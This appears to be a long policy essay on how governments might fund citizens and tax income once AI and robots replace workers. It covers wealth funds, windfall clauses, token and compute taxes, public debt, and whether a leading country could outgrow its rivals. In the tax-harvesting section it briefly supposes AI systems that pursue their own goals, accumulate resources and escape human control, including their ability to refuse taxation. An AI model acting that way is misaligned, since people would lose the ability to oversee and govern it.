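Norway made its first deposit of oil revenue in 1996. By the end of 2025 its fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year through the national budget, and it makes no payments to individuals. Both funds took decades to grow and began with oil that the state could already claim, but governments have no comparable claim on AI.

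*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fund that would be given 1 to 5% of the equity of companies that received major public research grants, computing or contracts. The fund would pay for citizen dividends, insurance for displaced workers, education and public services. If these companies were worth $10 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth about $880 per American and could pay each American $35 a year at a 4% return. Those payments would replace wages only if the companies' value grew about a thousandfold.

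AI companies have made similar suggestions. In January 2026 Amodei supported progressive taxation in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he also wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In April OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open the most important question, how much the companies should contribute, and neither proposal obliges a company to pay anything.

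A **windfall clause** would create such an obligation. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company promises in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion. If it promised a fifth of its profits above that level and earned $2.2 trillion, it would owe $220 billion, about $27 for every person on Earth. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because nobody expects to earn so much.

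A company that promises to share its future profits has a strong reason to change the terms later. OpenAI originally limited its investors' returns and promised the excess to its nonprofit parent. It removed the limit in 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead. If Growiec and colleagues are right, such a promise might also bind the wrong companies, since AI developers would make it while the owners of computers and robots earned the profits.

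**State-issued permits** would raise money before firms build the machines. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and colleagues (2026), in which countries confine AI-run industry to special zones and limit the production of robots and compute. Firms buy tradable permits at auction, and the revenue pays for a "Citizen's Dividend". If a robot cost $30,000 and were worth $100,000 to its buyer, a firm would pay up to $70,000 for the permit, so five million permits could raise $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. Permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax on capital because inspectors could watch the zones.

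Permits are valuable only while they are scarce. The European Union gave out too many carbon permits when it began its trading system in 2005, and by 2007 they were almost worthless. A country that limited robots when others did not would also fall behind its rivals. Unless permits expired, revenue would stop once firms had built everything they were allowed to.

Because nobody knows how quickly wages might fall, a government has good reason to combine some of these schemes. A basic income could begin within months of a collapse in wages if the government had already set up a way to pay it. Public ownership takes longer to provide much income, but buying shares early would protect people against losing their wages to full automation, and the government would lose little if full automation never came.

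### Countries that own little AI

Many poor countries have grown by importing equipment and employing cheap labour to use it. Since the 1990s, poor countries have on average grown somewhat faster than rich ones. Trammell and Patel say this has been true for about 75 years, which is longer than most evidence supports. Cheap labour is no longer an advantage once robots can replace it. Trammell and Patel expect incomes per person to remain roughly proportional to the capital each country has at the start.

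Export work could disappear before local work. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 a year and does the job of one person. It saves money where workers earn $40,000 but not where they earn $3,000, so local shops and building sites in a poor country would keep employing people. But as machines became cheaper, foreign customers could switch to automated suppliers. Call centres and back offices employ nearly two million people in the Philippines, and clothing makes up more than four fifths of Bangladesh's exports.

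Falling a few years behind would matter much more than in the past. If the leading economies doubled their output every year and a poor country began doing the same five years later, the ratio between their outputs would become 32 times as large.

Some countries could sell energy or minerals instead. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them, including about half of those in South Africa. A country could also save early and invest abroad, as Norway does, but most poor countries have little to save. Any country that did this would also depend on foreign governments to respect its ownership.

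Redistribution within a poor country would help less if foreign owners received most of the income. In Growiec and colleagues' model, foreign ownership can reduce inequality within the country, because the richest owners live elsewhere, but it lowers total income.

No existing agreement requires countries to share income from AI across borders, and the channels that do exist are small or depend on wages:

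- **Development aid** came to about $212 billion in 2024, or 0.33% of donors' national income, less than half the UN target of 0.7%. Several large donors have since cut it.
- **Remittances** are much larger. Migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, but that money comes mostly from wages, so it would shrink if automation reduced them.
- **The International Monetary Fund** created $650 billion of reserves for its members in 2021. It distributed them largely according to the size of each economy, and low-income countries received only about $21 billion.

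Under a windfall clause, a company could send money abroad without a treaty, because it can choose where to donate. A global basic income would require governments to agree on who pays. It would also need a way to get money to people whose own governments might take it.

Preventing extreme poverty would nevertheless be affordable. If donors' incomes grew tenfold and they still gave 0.33% of them in aid, the total would exceed $2 trillion a year. That is more than $2,600 for each of the roughly 800 million people who now live in extreme poverty, over twice the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. This could protect the poorest people from an absolute loss, though it would not stop the gap between countries from growing.

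## What a government could tax

Most schemes for sharing the income from automation need public money, and governments now raise much of their revenue from wages. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. The share is about two thirds in the United States and Germany, but less than a fifth in Chile. These figures somewhat overstate the dependence on wages, because personal income tax also falls on dividends, interest and business income.

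Governments also tax wages at higher rates than capital income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) calculates that EU countries together took 37% of labour income in tax in 2023 but about 20% of capital income, measured before depreciation. The gap ranged from about 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. A government therefore usually loses revenue when a company replaces an employee with a machine, even if total income stays the same.

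### Normal returns and rents

A tax on capital can do a lot of harm or almost none, depending on which part of the income it takes. The normal return is the part that is just enough to make an investment worthwhile. Suppose investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere, and a $10 million solar farm would earn $500,000 a year. If the government takes half of that, the farm yields only 2.5% and nobody builds it.

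Rent is income from an activity above the minimum the owner would need to continue it. Suppose someone collects $500,000 a year for a bare plot of land in a city centre. If the government takes half, the land is still there, and the owner still does best by letting it to the highest bidder. Monopoly profits can also be rents.

Rents are hard to recognise, however. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion in a new kind of chip. Nine lose everything and the tenth gets back $12 billion. Together the ten companies made only 20%, even though the winner's profit looks like an enormous rent. If a government taxed that profit away, few investors would take such a risk again.

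A cash-flow tax can separate rents from normal returns without anyone estimating either. A company deducts the whole cost of an investment immediately but cannot deduct interest. At a tax rate of 30%, an investment of $100 lowers the company's tax bill by $30, so it costs the company $70. If the investment brings in $110 a year later, the company pays $33 in tax and keeps $77, which is the same 10% return it would have earned without the tax. For this to work with risky investments, the government must also compensate companies for losses, which is difficult in practice.

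If explosive growth pushed normal returns close to 100%, a windfall tax on all profits above 10% would take mostly normal returns, while a cash-flow tax would adjust automatically to the higher rate. But companies that reinvested all their earnings would also deduct them all, so the government would collect almost nothing from them until they reinvested less.

### How much labour taxes could raise

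*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the future of taxation into two stages. In Stage 1, machines replace most workers, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In Stage 2, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes.

For Stage 1 they calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labour. Let α be the share of income that goes to capital, and let ε be the elasticity of labour supply, roughly the percentage by which people work less when their pay after tax falls by 1%. A higher tax rate takes more from each hour of work, but people work fewer hours. Revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where it makes up this share of output:

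(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 35% of income, labour taxes can raise at most about 49% of output. If capital receives 90%, they can raise at most 9.5%. The United States now raises about 25% of its output in taxes. Labour taxes alone could not raise that much if the labour share fell below about 29%, and at that share the government would have to take 87.5% of all wages.

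No government would want to collect the maximum, 49% of output. It would have to tax wages at about 75%, and people would work so much less that output would be more than a third lower than without the tax.

Labour-tax revenue could still grow in absolute terms, because total wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. A government that only wanted to keep buying what it buys now could then afford to do so. It would have trouble if public services became more expensive as the economy grew, or if millions of people lost their jobs and needed support.

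### Growth that does not balance the budget

Bastani and colleagues estimate how an early phase of automation would affect European budgets. In their model, companies produce goods for the market, the state pays for services such as health care and education, and machines take over some of the tasks in each sector. They use 2023 data for the EU as a whole and for each member state, hold tax rates fixed, and assume that a machine initially saves 20% of the cost of a task it takes over.

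In the main scenario, machines take over an additional 5% of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but the budget deficit, excluding interest, rises by 0.87% of value added (a measure close to GDP). Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points, and governments tax labour 17.4 points more heavily than capital. The product of these two figures, 0.79%, accounts for most of the rise in the deficit. The rest arises because public services need more labour than other production, so rising wages make them relatively more expensive. The total rise in the deficit ranges from 0.41% in Luxembourg to 1.43% in Slovakia.

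These results assume that public services expand by about 11% because people want more of them as they grow richer. If governments froze services at their present level, the deficit would fall by 1.54% of value added instead. They could expand services by 7.3% without changing the deficit.

The main scenario assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they only kept up with prices, governments would save about 2% of value added, which would more than cancel the increase in the deficit, but pensioners would fall behind everyone else.

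This is far from explosive growth. The model has no unemployment, and the 12% is the total effect of automation, however many years it takes. But we can use the same tax rates to estimate roughly how much revenue the EU would lose if the labour share fell from its present 52% to zero. The loss would be about 9% of value added. That would be a severe fiscal crisis, but governments would still collect taxes on capital and consumption. They could close the gap by taxing capital as heavily as they now tax labour, though much of that tax would fall on normal returns.

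### Why consumption taxes come next

Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax consumption, because a constant consumption tax does not discourage saving. Suppose the tax is 37.5%, so that someone with $137.50 can buy goods worth $100 before tax. If they instead invest the money until it doubles, the resulting $275 buys goods worth $200. The tax takes about 27% of the money in both cases, so spending it sooner has no tax advantage.

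A tax on investment returns takes a larger share of people's savings the longer they wait to spend them, and fast growth would make this much worse. At a return of 100% a year, an investment grows 32-fold in five years. If the government takes half of each year's return, the investment grows only 7.6-fold.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a 37.5% tax on consumption to replace all its current taxes. This rate is tax revenue, about 25% of output, divided by consumption, about two thirds of output. But during an industrial explosion, people might consume a much smaller share of output because owners would reinvest more. To raise the same 25% of output, the rate would have to be 50% if people consumed half of output and 125% if they consumed a fifth.

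High tax rates would give people more reason to hide purchases or make things for themselves. For example, a tax on all goods makes a dishwasher more expensive but does not tax the time people spend washing dishes by hand. The economic damage from these changes in behavior grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate about quadruples the damage.

Economists now mostly recommend taxing all goods at the same rate, because taxes do more harm by discouraging work than by distorting which goods people buy. Korinek and Lockwood expect that to change once few people work. Governments could then gain more from taxing some goods at higher rates, especially goods that people use together with something untaxed. If a consumption tax still could not raise enough, a modest tax on capital income would help, because it would hardly affect how much people save and would collect most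 from those who own the most.

A sudden change would also hurt people who had already paid income tax on their savings. A retired couple who expected to spend $100,000 of taxed savings could buy only about $73,000 worth of goods with it. Korinek and Lockwood recognise that an unexpected rise in consumption taxes is partly a tax on existing wealth, which is why it can redistribute so much.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, which responds to an earlier draft of their paper, Weinzierl (2025) finds these changes less radical than they do. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT), and the United States exempts many kinds of saving from income tax, which makes its income tax resemble a tax on consumption. In their final version, Korinek and Lockwood accept that existing tax systems may be fairly well prepared. This is more convincing for Europe than for the United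 States, which has no national VAT to expand.

Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their careers. He doubts that a universal basic income would be enough and suggests using tax revenue to subsidise work that people find meaningful, even if the market pays little for it. He also defends taxes on capital income, which most countries already have. Such taxes may reduce investment, but he thinks they help make the political and economic system legitimate, and that legitimacy will matter more when the owners of AI have gained enormously.

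### Harvesting what machines produce

A consumption tax raises little if people consume only a small part of what the economy produces. This could happen even with AI systems under human control, if a few owners already had everything they wanted and let their companies reinvest almost all their profits. It could also happen if AI systems accumulated resources to pursue their own goals. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments would then have to tax capital, including its normal return.

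Setting the tax rate has been compared to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree. In the model behind this comparison, an AI entity owns all the machines. Each year it spends some of its resources on its own goals, and the government cannot tax that share. The government takes a fixed percentage of the rest for people to consume, and the entity reinvests what remains. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves fewer machines to tax later.

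Suppose machines worth 100 grow to 120 in a year, after the entity's own spending. With a 4% tax, people receive 4.8 and the entity reinvests 115.2. With a 10% tax, people receive 12, but the stock of machines grows by only 8% a year instead of 15.2%. After about 14 years the lower tax pays people more each year, and its advantage keeps growing.

The best tax rate depends on how patient people are. If they value next year's well-being at 96% of this year's, the best rate is 4%, the same as their discount rate. Because the tax is on the machines themselves, it takes much more than 4% of the income they produce. In the example, the tax of 4.8 is almost a quarter of the year's growth of 20.

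The 4% rate is independent of how fast the machines multiply only because the model assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Faster growth then makes waiting more productive, but it also makes people richer in the future, which reduces the value of an additional dollar to them by exactly enough to cancel the gain.

Korinek and Lockwood think it more realistic that extra consumption loses value faster than this. On that assumption, they calculate a rate of about 11% when machines grow by 20% a year before tax. The same formula gives about 31% if machines could double every year. The 4% figure is therefore a poor guide to explosive growth, when people would have good reason to consume much more of the gains immediately.

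The model also assumes that the entity never responds to the tax by spending more on its own goals, and it gives the entity's well-being no weight. Most importantly, it assumes that the government can collect the tax. Weinzierl asks why AI systems would allow people to tax them if people no longer controlled them. Nothing in the model explains why they would. The model is more useful where people still own or run the AI, because courts and tax authorities could then enforce the tax.

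Corporate income tax would be a natural starting point because it already applies to legal entities that are not people. But companies can currently deduct depreciation and interest, so the normal return goes largely untaxed. A harvesting tax would deliberately take part of that return.

### Comparing the taxes

| Tax | What it falls on | What it discourages | How payers could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
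| Tokens | AI services | Paying for AI | Running a model on their own computers |
| Compute | Chips and data centres | Building or using computing power | Moving abroad or writing more efficient software |
| Robots | Machines that do physical work | Automating factories | Reclassifying robots as ordinary equipment |
| Land | The value of bare land | Very little | Disputing the valuation |
| Energy | Electricity and fuel | Production that uses a lot of energy | Moving abroad |
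| Wealth | Everything residents own | Saving | Moving, hiding assets or undervaluing them |

**Token taxes** have attracted the most attention. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on a surcharge, for example 10% of the amount billed, that AI companies would pay to the customer's country. Countries would receive revenue even if they had no AI companies of their own and the computers were elsewhere.

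They propose three ways to check what a company owes:

- The cloud provider that runs the model compares the company's reported tokens with its own records.
- If that fails, the tax authority charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
- As a last resort, auditors inspect how the model generates its output.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the first two methods reliable. Governments would have to rely on inspections, which companies would resist because inspections reveal trade secrets. A company could also escape the tax by running an openly available model on its own computers. To find such companies, governments might need a register of advanced chips.

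Critics doubt that tokens are a sensible unit to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarises the objections of one critic, Dave Friedman. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could lower the token count without changing the service. The price per token has also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a tax fixed in cents could soon exceed the price of the service.

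Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of the bill, which avoids the problem of falling prices. But a government could collect such a tax through its VAT, as Korinek and Lockwood would, without counting tokens.

A larger weakness is that the proposal would not remove the tax advantage of machines over workers, which is one of the main reasons Irwin and colleagues give for taxing automation. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt AI that businesses use in production, so as not to discourage investment. This may be good tax policy, but a company that replaced its call-centre staff with AI would pay no token tax.

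**Compute taxes** can apply to owning chips or to the number of calculations they perform. Calculations are easier to measure than tokens, but a company that generated the same text with half as many calculations would pay half as much tax. Taxing compute used in production also discourages investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save it for Stage 2.

**Robot taxes** have the same drawback. But while workers are still valuable, a robot tax could encourage companies to develop tools that help people instead of replacing them. That benefit would disappear once machines could do almost everything better than people.

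**Land taxes** do the least damage, since nobody can move land or produce less of it. Korinek and Lockwood make the same case for taxing radio frequencies, satellite orbits and data that nobody can reproduce. They also mention rare-earth deposits, but warn that a heavy tax would discourage companies from exploring for new ones. Land could become a much larger source of revenue in an industrial explosion if factories competed for the same sites.

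**Energy taxes** are easy to collect from large data centres because power companies already measure how much electricity the centres use. The US senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed one. The tax on a given amount of energy would be the same whether or not the data centre made a profit. But if waste heat began to limit growth, an energy tax would make companies pay for the damage their heat caused.

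**Wealth taxes** greatly reduce inequality in Wossnig's simulation. A 1% annual tax eventually lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to about 0.19, and a 2% tax lowers it to 0.15. Higher rates don't reduce it further, and at 5% households hold 7.6% of their wealth abroad. Wossnig regards these effects as upper limits because the government in the model takes shares at book value, without having to sell them or causing their price to fall.

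Explosive growth would also change how much of investors' income a given wealth-tax rate takes. A 2% wealth tax takes two fifths of their income if they earn 5% a year, but only a fiftieth if they earn 100%. A rate that now seems very high could then barely slow the growth of large fortunes.

### When foreigners own the AI

Wossnig mainly asks what a country can tax if it imports its AI. In his simulation of Britain, robots operate in the country and earn an ordinary return, but an American or Chinese company owns the AI models and charges British businesses a licence fee well above its costs. The businesses deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so about 13% of British output leaves the country each year almost untaxed. The foreign owner uses the money to buy British companies.

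The table shows the long-run results.

| British policy | Revenue from capital and AI (% of output) | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees paid abroad, with the proceeds given to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

A tax on robots is easy to collect but misses most of a foreign owner's profit. A tax on British residents' wealth misses it too, because the owner lives elsewhere. A levy on AI revenue works better because it depends on sales in Britain, so moving the servers abroad does not reduce it.

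The owner can still shift profits by recording British sales in a low-tax country. When profit-shifting becomes easier in the simulation, revenue under a full set of taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. The foreign-owned share of capital rises from 34% to 48%, because the owner has more money left to invest. A levy would therefore need strict rules about where a company records its sales.

The owner might also respond by supplying less capable AI. When the simulation includes this response, output falls to about four fifths of its untaxed level, although revenue still rises with the tax rate. Wossnig limited the size of this effect to keep the results plausible, so the fall in output only illustrates the risk.

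Bastani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In their main scenario, the EU deficit rises by 0.87% of value added. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds and pay tax only in their home countries, it rises by 2.9%. If the host country taxes the income from that capital, it rises by only 0.8%.

Such taxes are politically difficult. Many treaties limit taxes on cross-border licence fees to 15% or less, and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries, such as the EU, could resist this pressure better than a single country.

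International agreements on corporate tax offer limited help. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals, which weakens the incentive to move profits to tax havens. But most of the additional revenue goes to the companies' home countries or to the tax havens. In January 2026 the participating countries also agreed to exempt American-owned multinationals from much of the system.

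In countries that own the AI, the profits stay at home but increase inequality. These countries can use ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains, though they risk driving their AI companies abroad.

These results depend on a few companies continuing to charge much more for AI than it costs them. Wossnig assumes that they can keep a quarter of what AI-assisted thinking produces, but leading AI companies have so far made losses. If software became abundant instead, as Growiec and colleagues expect under full automation, a levy on AI revenue would raise little, and the robot tax would become more important.

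In Wossnig's simulation, if competition drives down the price of AI, foreign ownership and the revenue from taxing AI both fall towards zero. Supporting openly available models could therefore prevent foreign owners from buying up the economy of a country that imports AI, but it would not help to fund public services.

The 69% figure for foreign ownership also assumes that the owner can spend its profits only on British assets. If the owner spent them all on British goods, it would own none of the capital, but less would be left to invest in Britain and output would be at least a quarter lower.

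A delayed levy would be less effective if the foreign owner did keep buying British assets, because it would reduce future purchases but would not return what the owner already owned. Wossnig tested the effect of delay only for a wealth tax. The later the government introduced the tax, the more inequality remained at the end, and each additional delay did more harm than the one before.

### Public debt

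Rapid growth would at first make existing debts easier to pay. Suppose a government owes the equivalent of one year's output, pays 4% interest and balances the rest of its budget. If the economy grows by 30% a year, the debt falls to a third of annual output within five years.

This benefit would not last, because governments replace old bonds with new ones. About a third of the US government's tradable debt matures within a year. Investors who could earn 30% or more from factories would not lend to a government at 4%. Once the interest rate caught up with the growth rate, the debt would stop shrinking relative to output. Much of the earlier gain would come at the expense of those who held old bonds, including many pension funds.

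In Wossnig's simulation, automation makes the economy much richer, but a government that promises everyone a basic income while taxing incomes at only 15% still has to keep borrowing, and interest makes its debt grow without limit. Governments that tax enough to cover their promises stay solvent and gradually build up a public investment fund.

A country whose economy did not take off would be in the most danger. If it had to borrow at 30% while growing at 3%, its debt would double relative to output about every three years, even if its revenue covered all its spending except interest. This could happen to a poor country that borrowed abroad and had just lost its export industries to automation.

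If prices of physical goods rose at first, as Binder expects, the real value of existing debts would fall. Automated production could later make many goods cheaper. If average prices fell, those debts would become harder to repay.

A government that expected explosive growth could borrow for 30 years at today's interest rates and buy shares. If growth accelerated, the shares would probably gain far more than the interest on the loan, just as revenue from taxes on wages was falling. If growth did not accelerate, taxpayers would bear the risk of an ordinary stock market investment made with borrowed money. A government could reduce that risk by buying shares gradually with tax revenue, but it would then own fewer when growth accelerated.

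## Whether a leading country could outgrow its rivals

A country could tax automation well and still shrink relative to a rival that grew faster. But if two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size doesn't change. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and would still be after both had doubled ten times.

Binder's fully automated economy grows in this way. If it could also turn output into better technology, as in Davidson's feedback loop, it would grow faster as it got larger, and a small lead could widen by itself.

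Davidson's Forethought essay on outgrowing the world illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years and *k* measures how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the economy's current size. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, so the larger one grows at 2% a year at first and the smaller one at 1%.

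| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The smaller economy almost doubles but ends up with about 2% of total output. The equation is simplified and breaks down near year 50, when it gives the larger economy infinite output. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years before one country could produce the vast majority of it.

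### Trade and foreign suppliers

The equation treats each country as if it produced everything itself. Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off from trade, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that only a country or bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest.

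The United States and its allies already produce more than half. The United States might also get there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (This works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.)

The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers. Without ASML, American companies would have to rediscover how to build its machines before they could make more of the best chips. Davidson imagines that the United States already produces more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading, and that output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The United States would still be ahead, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in about 19 months. It could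 also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms.

This example depends on everyone losing the same share of output. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output, and its output falls to a third of its former level while everyone else's falls to half. Both sides would then produce the same amount. A country that led in AI but imported its magnets, memory chips and chip-making machines could easily lose a larger share than its rivals.

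### Copying, theft and the fear of a precedent

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that rivals can copy the leader's technology. A country at the frontier has to invent new technology, while others can imitate it. Imitation helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States. AI is also easy to imitate. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more time to think, and the graph alone helped competitors build similar models. Competitors can also train on the answers of any model they can pay to use, and engineers can take apart any robot they can buy.

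Companies in the leading country would spread the technology by selling it abroad, because they would profit from it. An American AI might teach workers in an existing German factory to build robots, but the factory and the robots would be in Germany. Since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place elsewhere, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. The American government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

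Countries might also hesitate because of the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal members form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that no bloc formed at all. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The second reply does not apply to an American-led bloc of several countries. The United States would produce nearly half of the bloc's output, so its allies would have good reason to ask for guarantees first.

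Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian countries is most likely to make that effort. A country that succeeded could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space.

He considers it less likely, but possible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that owned $1 trillion of machines and had the best AI to itself for nine months would have to double its machines every month to overtake everyone else in that time. At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years, even if nobody else grew.

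### Whether secrecy would become easier

A leader does not have to make more discoveries than everyone else combined to pull ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagines research projects that can either publish their discoveries or keep them secret. If the leader makes 12 discoveries a month and keeps them secret, while nine rivals make ten each and publish them, the leader can use 102 discoveries a month but each rival can use only 90.

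The rivals could reverse this by sharing only with one another, which would leave the leader with its own 12. Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, thinks such a coalition would be hard to maintain because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

Kokotajlo also argued that leaks would not speed up as much as research. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. If technology advanced 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months would be worth 30 years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain the power to dominate the world at 30% or more, even if progress was continuous. He warned that this was an argument by analogy. One of his examples counts against it, because Britain tried to keep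 its early industrial technology at home and failed. He replied that a whole economy is harder to keep secret than an AI project.

Kokotajlo has since told Davidson that secrecy would become easier once AIs did the research, because very few people would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. He added that foreign engineers who took the leader's products apart would still work at human speed. Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too, and that a finished product gives a copier a head start over an inventor.

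They disagree mainly about how good the follower's AI would be. Davidson accepts that a follower six months behind might copy too slowly while AI was improving extremely fast. But once progress slowed, the follower would soon have equally good AI. It could then catch up if the industrial explosion continued for years after that.

The leader would therefore have to turn its lead in AI into factories before the follower's AI caught up. A country with a quarter of the world's industry needs about 1.6 more doublings than everyone else to reach half. If nobody else grew, this would take 19 months at one doubling a year but less than five months at one doubling every three months. Binder's estimates of the doubling time with today's production methods are much closer to a year than to three months, and the economy would first need several years to build enough machine tools and power stations.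 A six-month lead in AI would probably be too short unless new technology made factories multiply much faster than he calculates.

### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up by economic means. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when this would happen. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it. One version adds a gap in ordinary capital. Together these gaps determine the gap in income.

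Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. Imitation and saturated markets work against the leader. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows once any initial head start has faded:

change in *x* per year = *ax* + *βz*

change in *z* per year = *ρx* + *cz*

*x* is the gap in quality and *z* is the gap in use, and zero means the two sides are equal. *a* and *c* are negative if each gap tends to close by itself. *β* measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and *ρ* measures how much use increases when AI is better.

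The lead grows if *βρ* is greater than *ac*. If each gap would shrink by about 20% a year on its own, *a* and *c* are both −0.2, so *ac* is 0.04. The lead then fades if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, since *βρ* is 0.01, but keeps growing if both are 0.3, since *βρ* is 0.09. The lead always grows if *a* is positive, which means that better AI speeds up its own improvement. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

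When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use more AI than its chips allow, but it can spend its extra income on more chips. Whether it pulls away then depends heavily on how much it reinvests. If the gaps in quality and hardware each shrink by 20% a year and investment responds quickly, a leader that devotes about 10% of GDP to AI hardware pulls away when *β* is above 0.2. At 1% of GDP, *β* would have to exceed 3.8, but Sytsma considers values only up to 1.

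Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth, the two sides converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how many simulations converged.

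An intelligence explosion was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and learning from wider use drove only two. However, Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight simulations had an intelligence explosion built in. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6% of the others. If an intelligence explosion is unlikely, extreme gaps are therefore far less likely than the overall results suggest.

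The model also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Sytsma shows that a lead could still reinforce itself without this assumption, but wider use of AI would add less to income as long as people still did important work. The model leaves out trade in goods and services. It also assumes that catching up gets no easier as the follower falls further behind. If it did get easier, the gap might stop growing once it was very large.

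Sytsma then tests how the follower could respond once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, suppliers and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
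|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to stop an intelligence explosion from producing a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by little more than a year on average. If the follower acted much earlier, strong denial prevented about a quarter of these gaps. Without an intelligence explosion, starting early mattered mainly for the weaker measures, because strong denial worked about as well when it began somewhat later. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 simulations, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

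A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could hardly deny the leader chips unless it controlled a supplier that the leader could not replace. Most of today's chip controls are US restrictions on China, which would widen the gap in Sytsma's model if the United States were the leader.

### Would authoritarian states reinvest more?

A country behind in AI might still catch up by reinvesting more. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI.

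China invests about 40% of its GDP and the United States a little over 20%. Suppose each could double its output in ten months by reinvesting everything, but China reinvested only 40% and the United States only 20%. China's output would then double every 25 months and America's every 50. Even if the United States started twice as large, China would catch up in a little over four years. China's government could also override the kind of local opposition that has held up data centres in Texas and Virginia.

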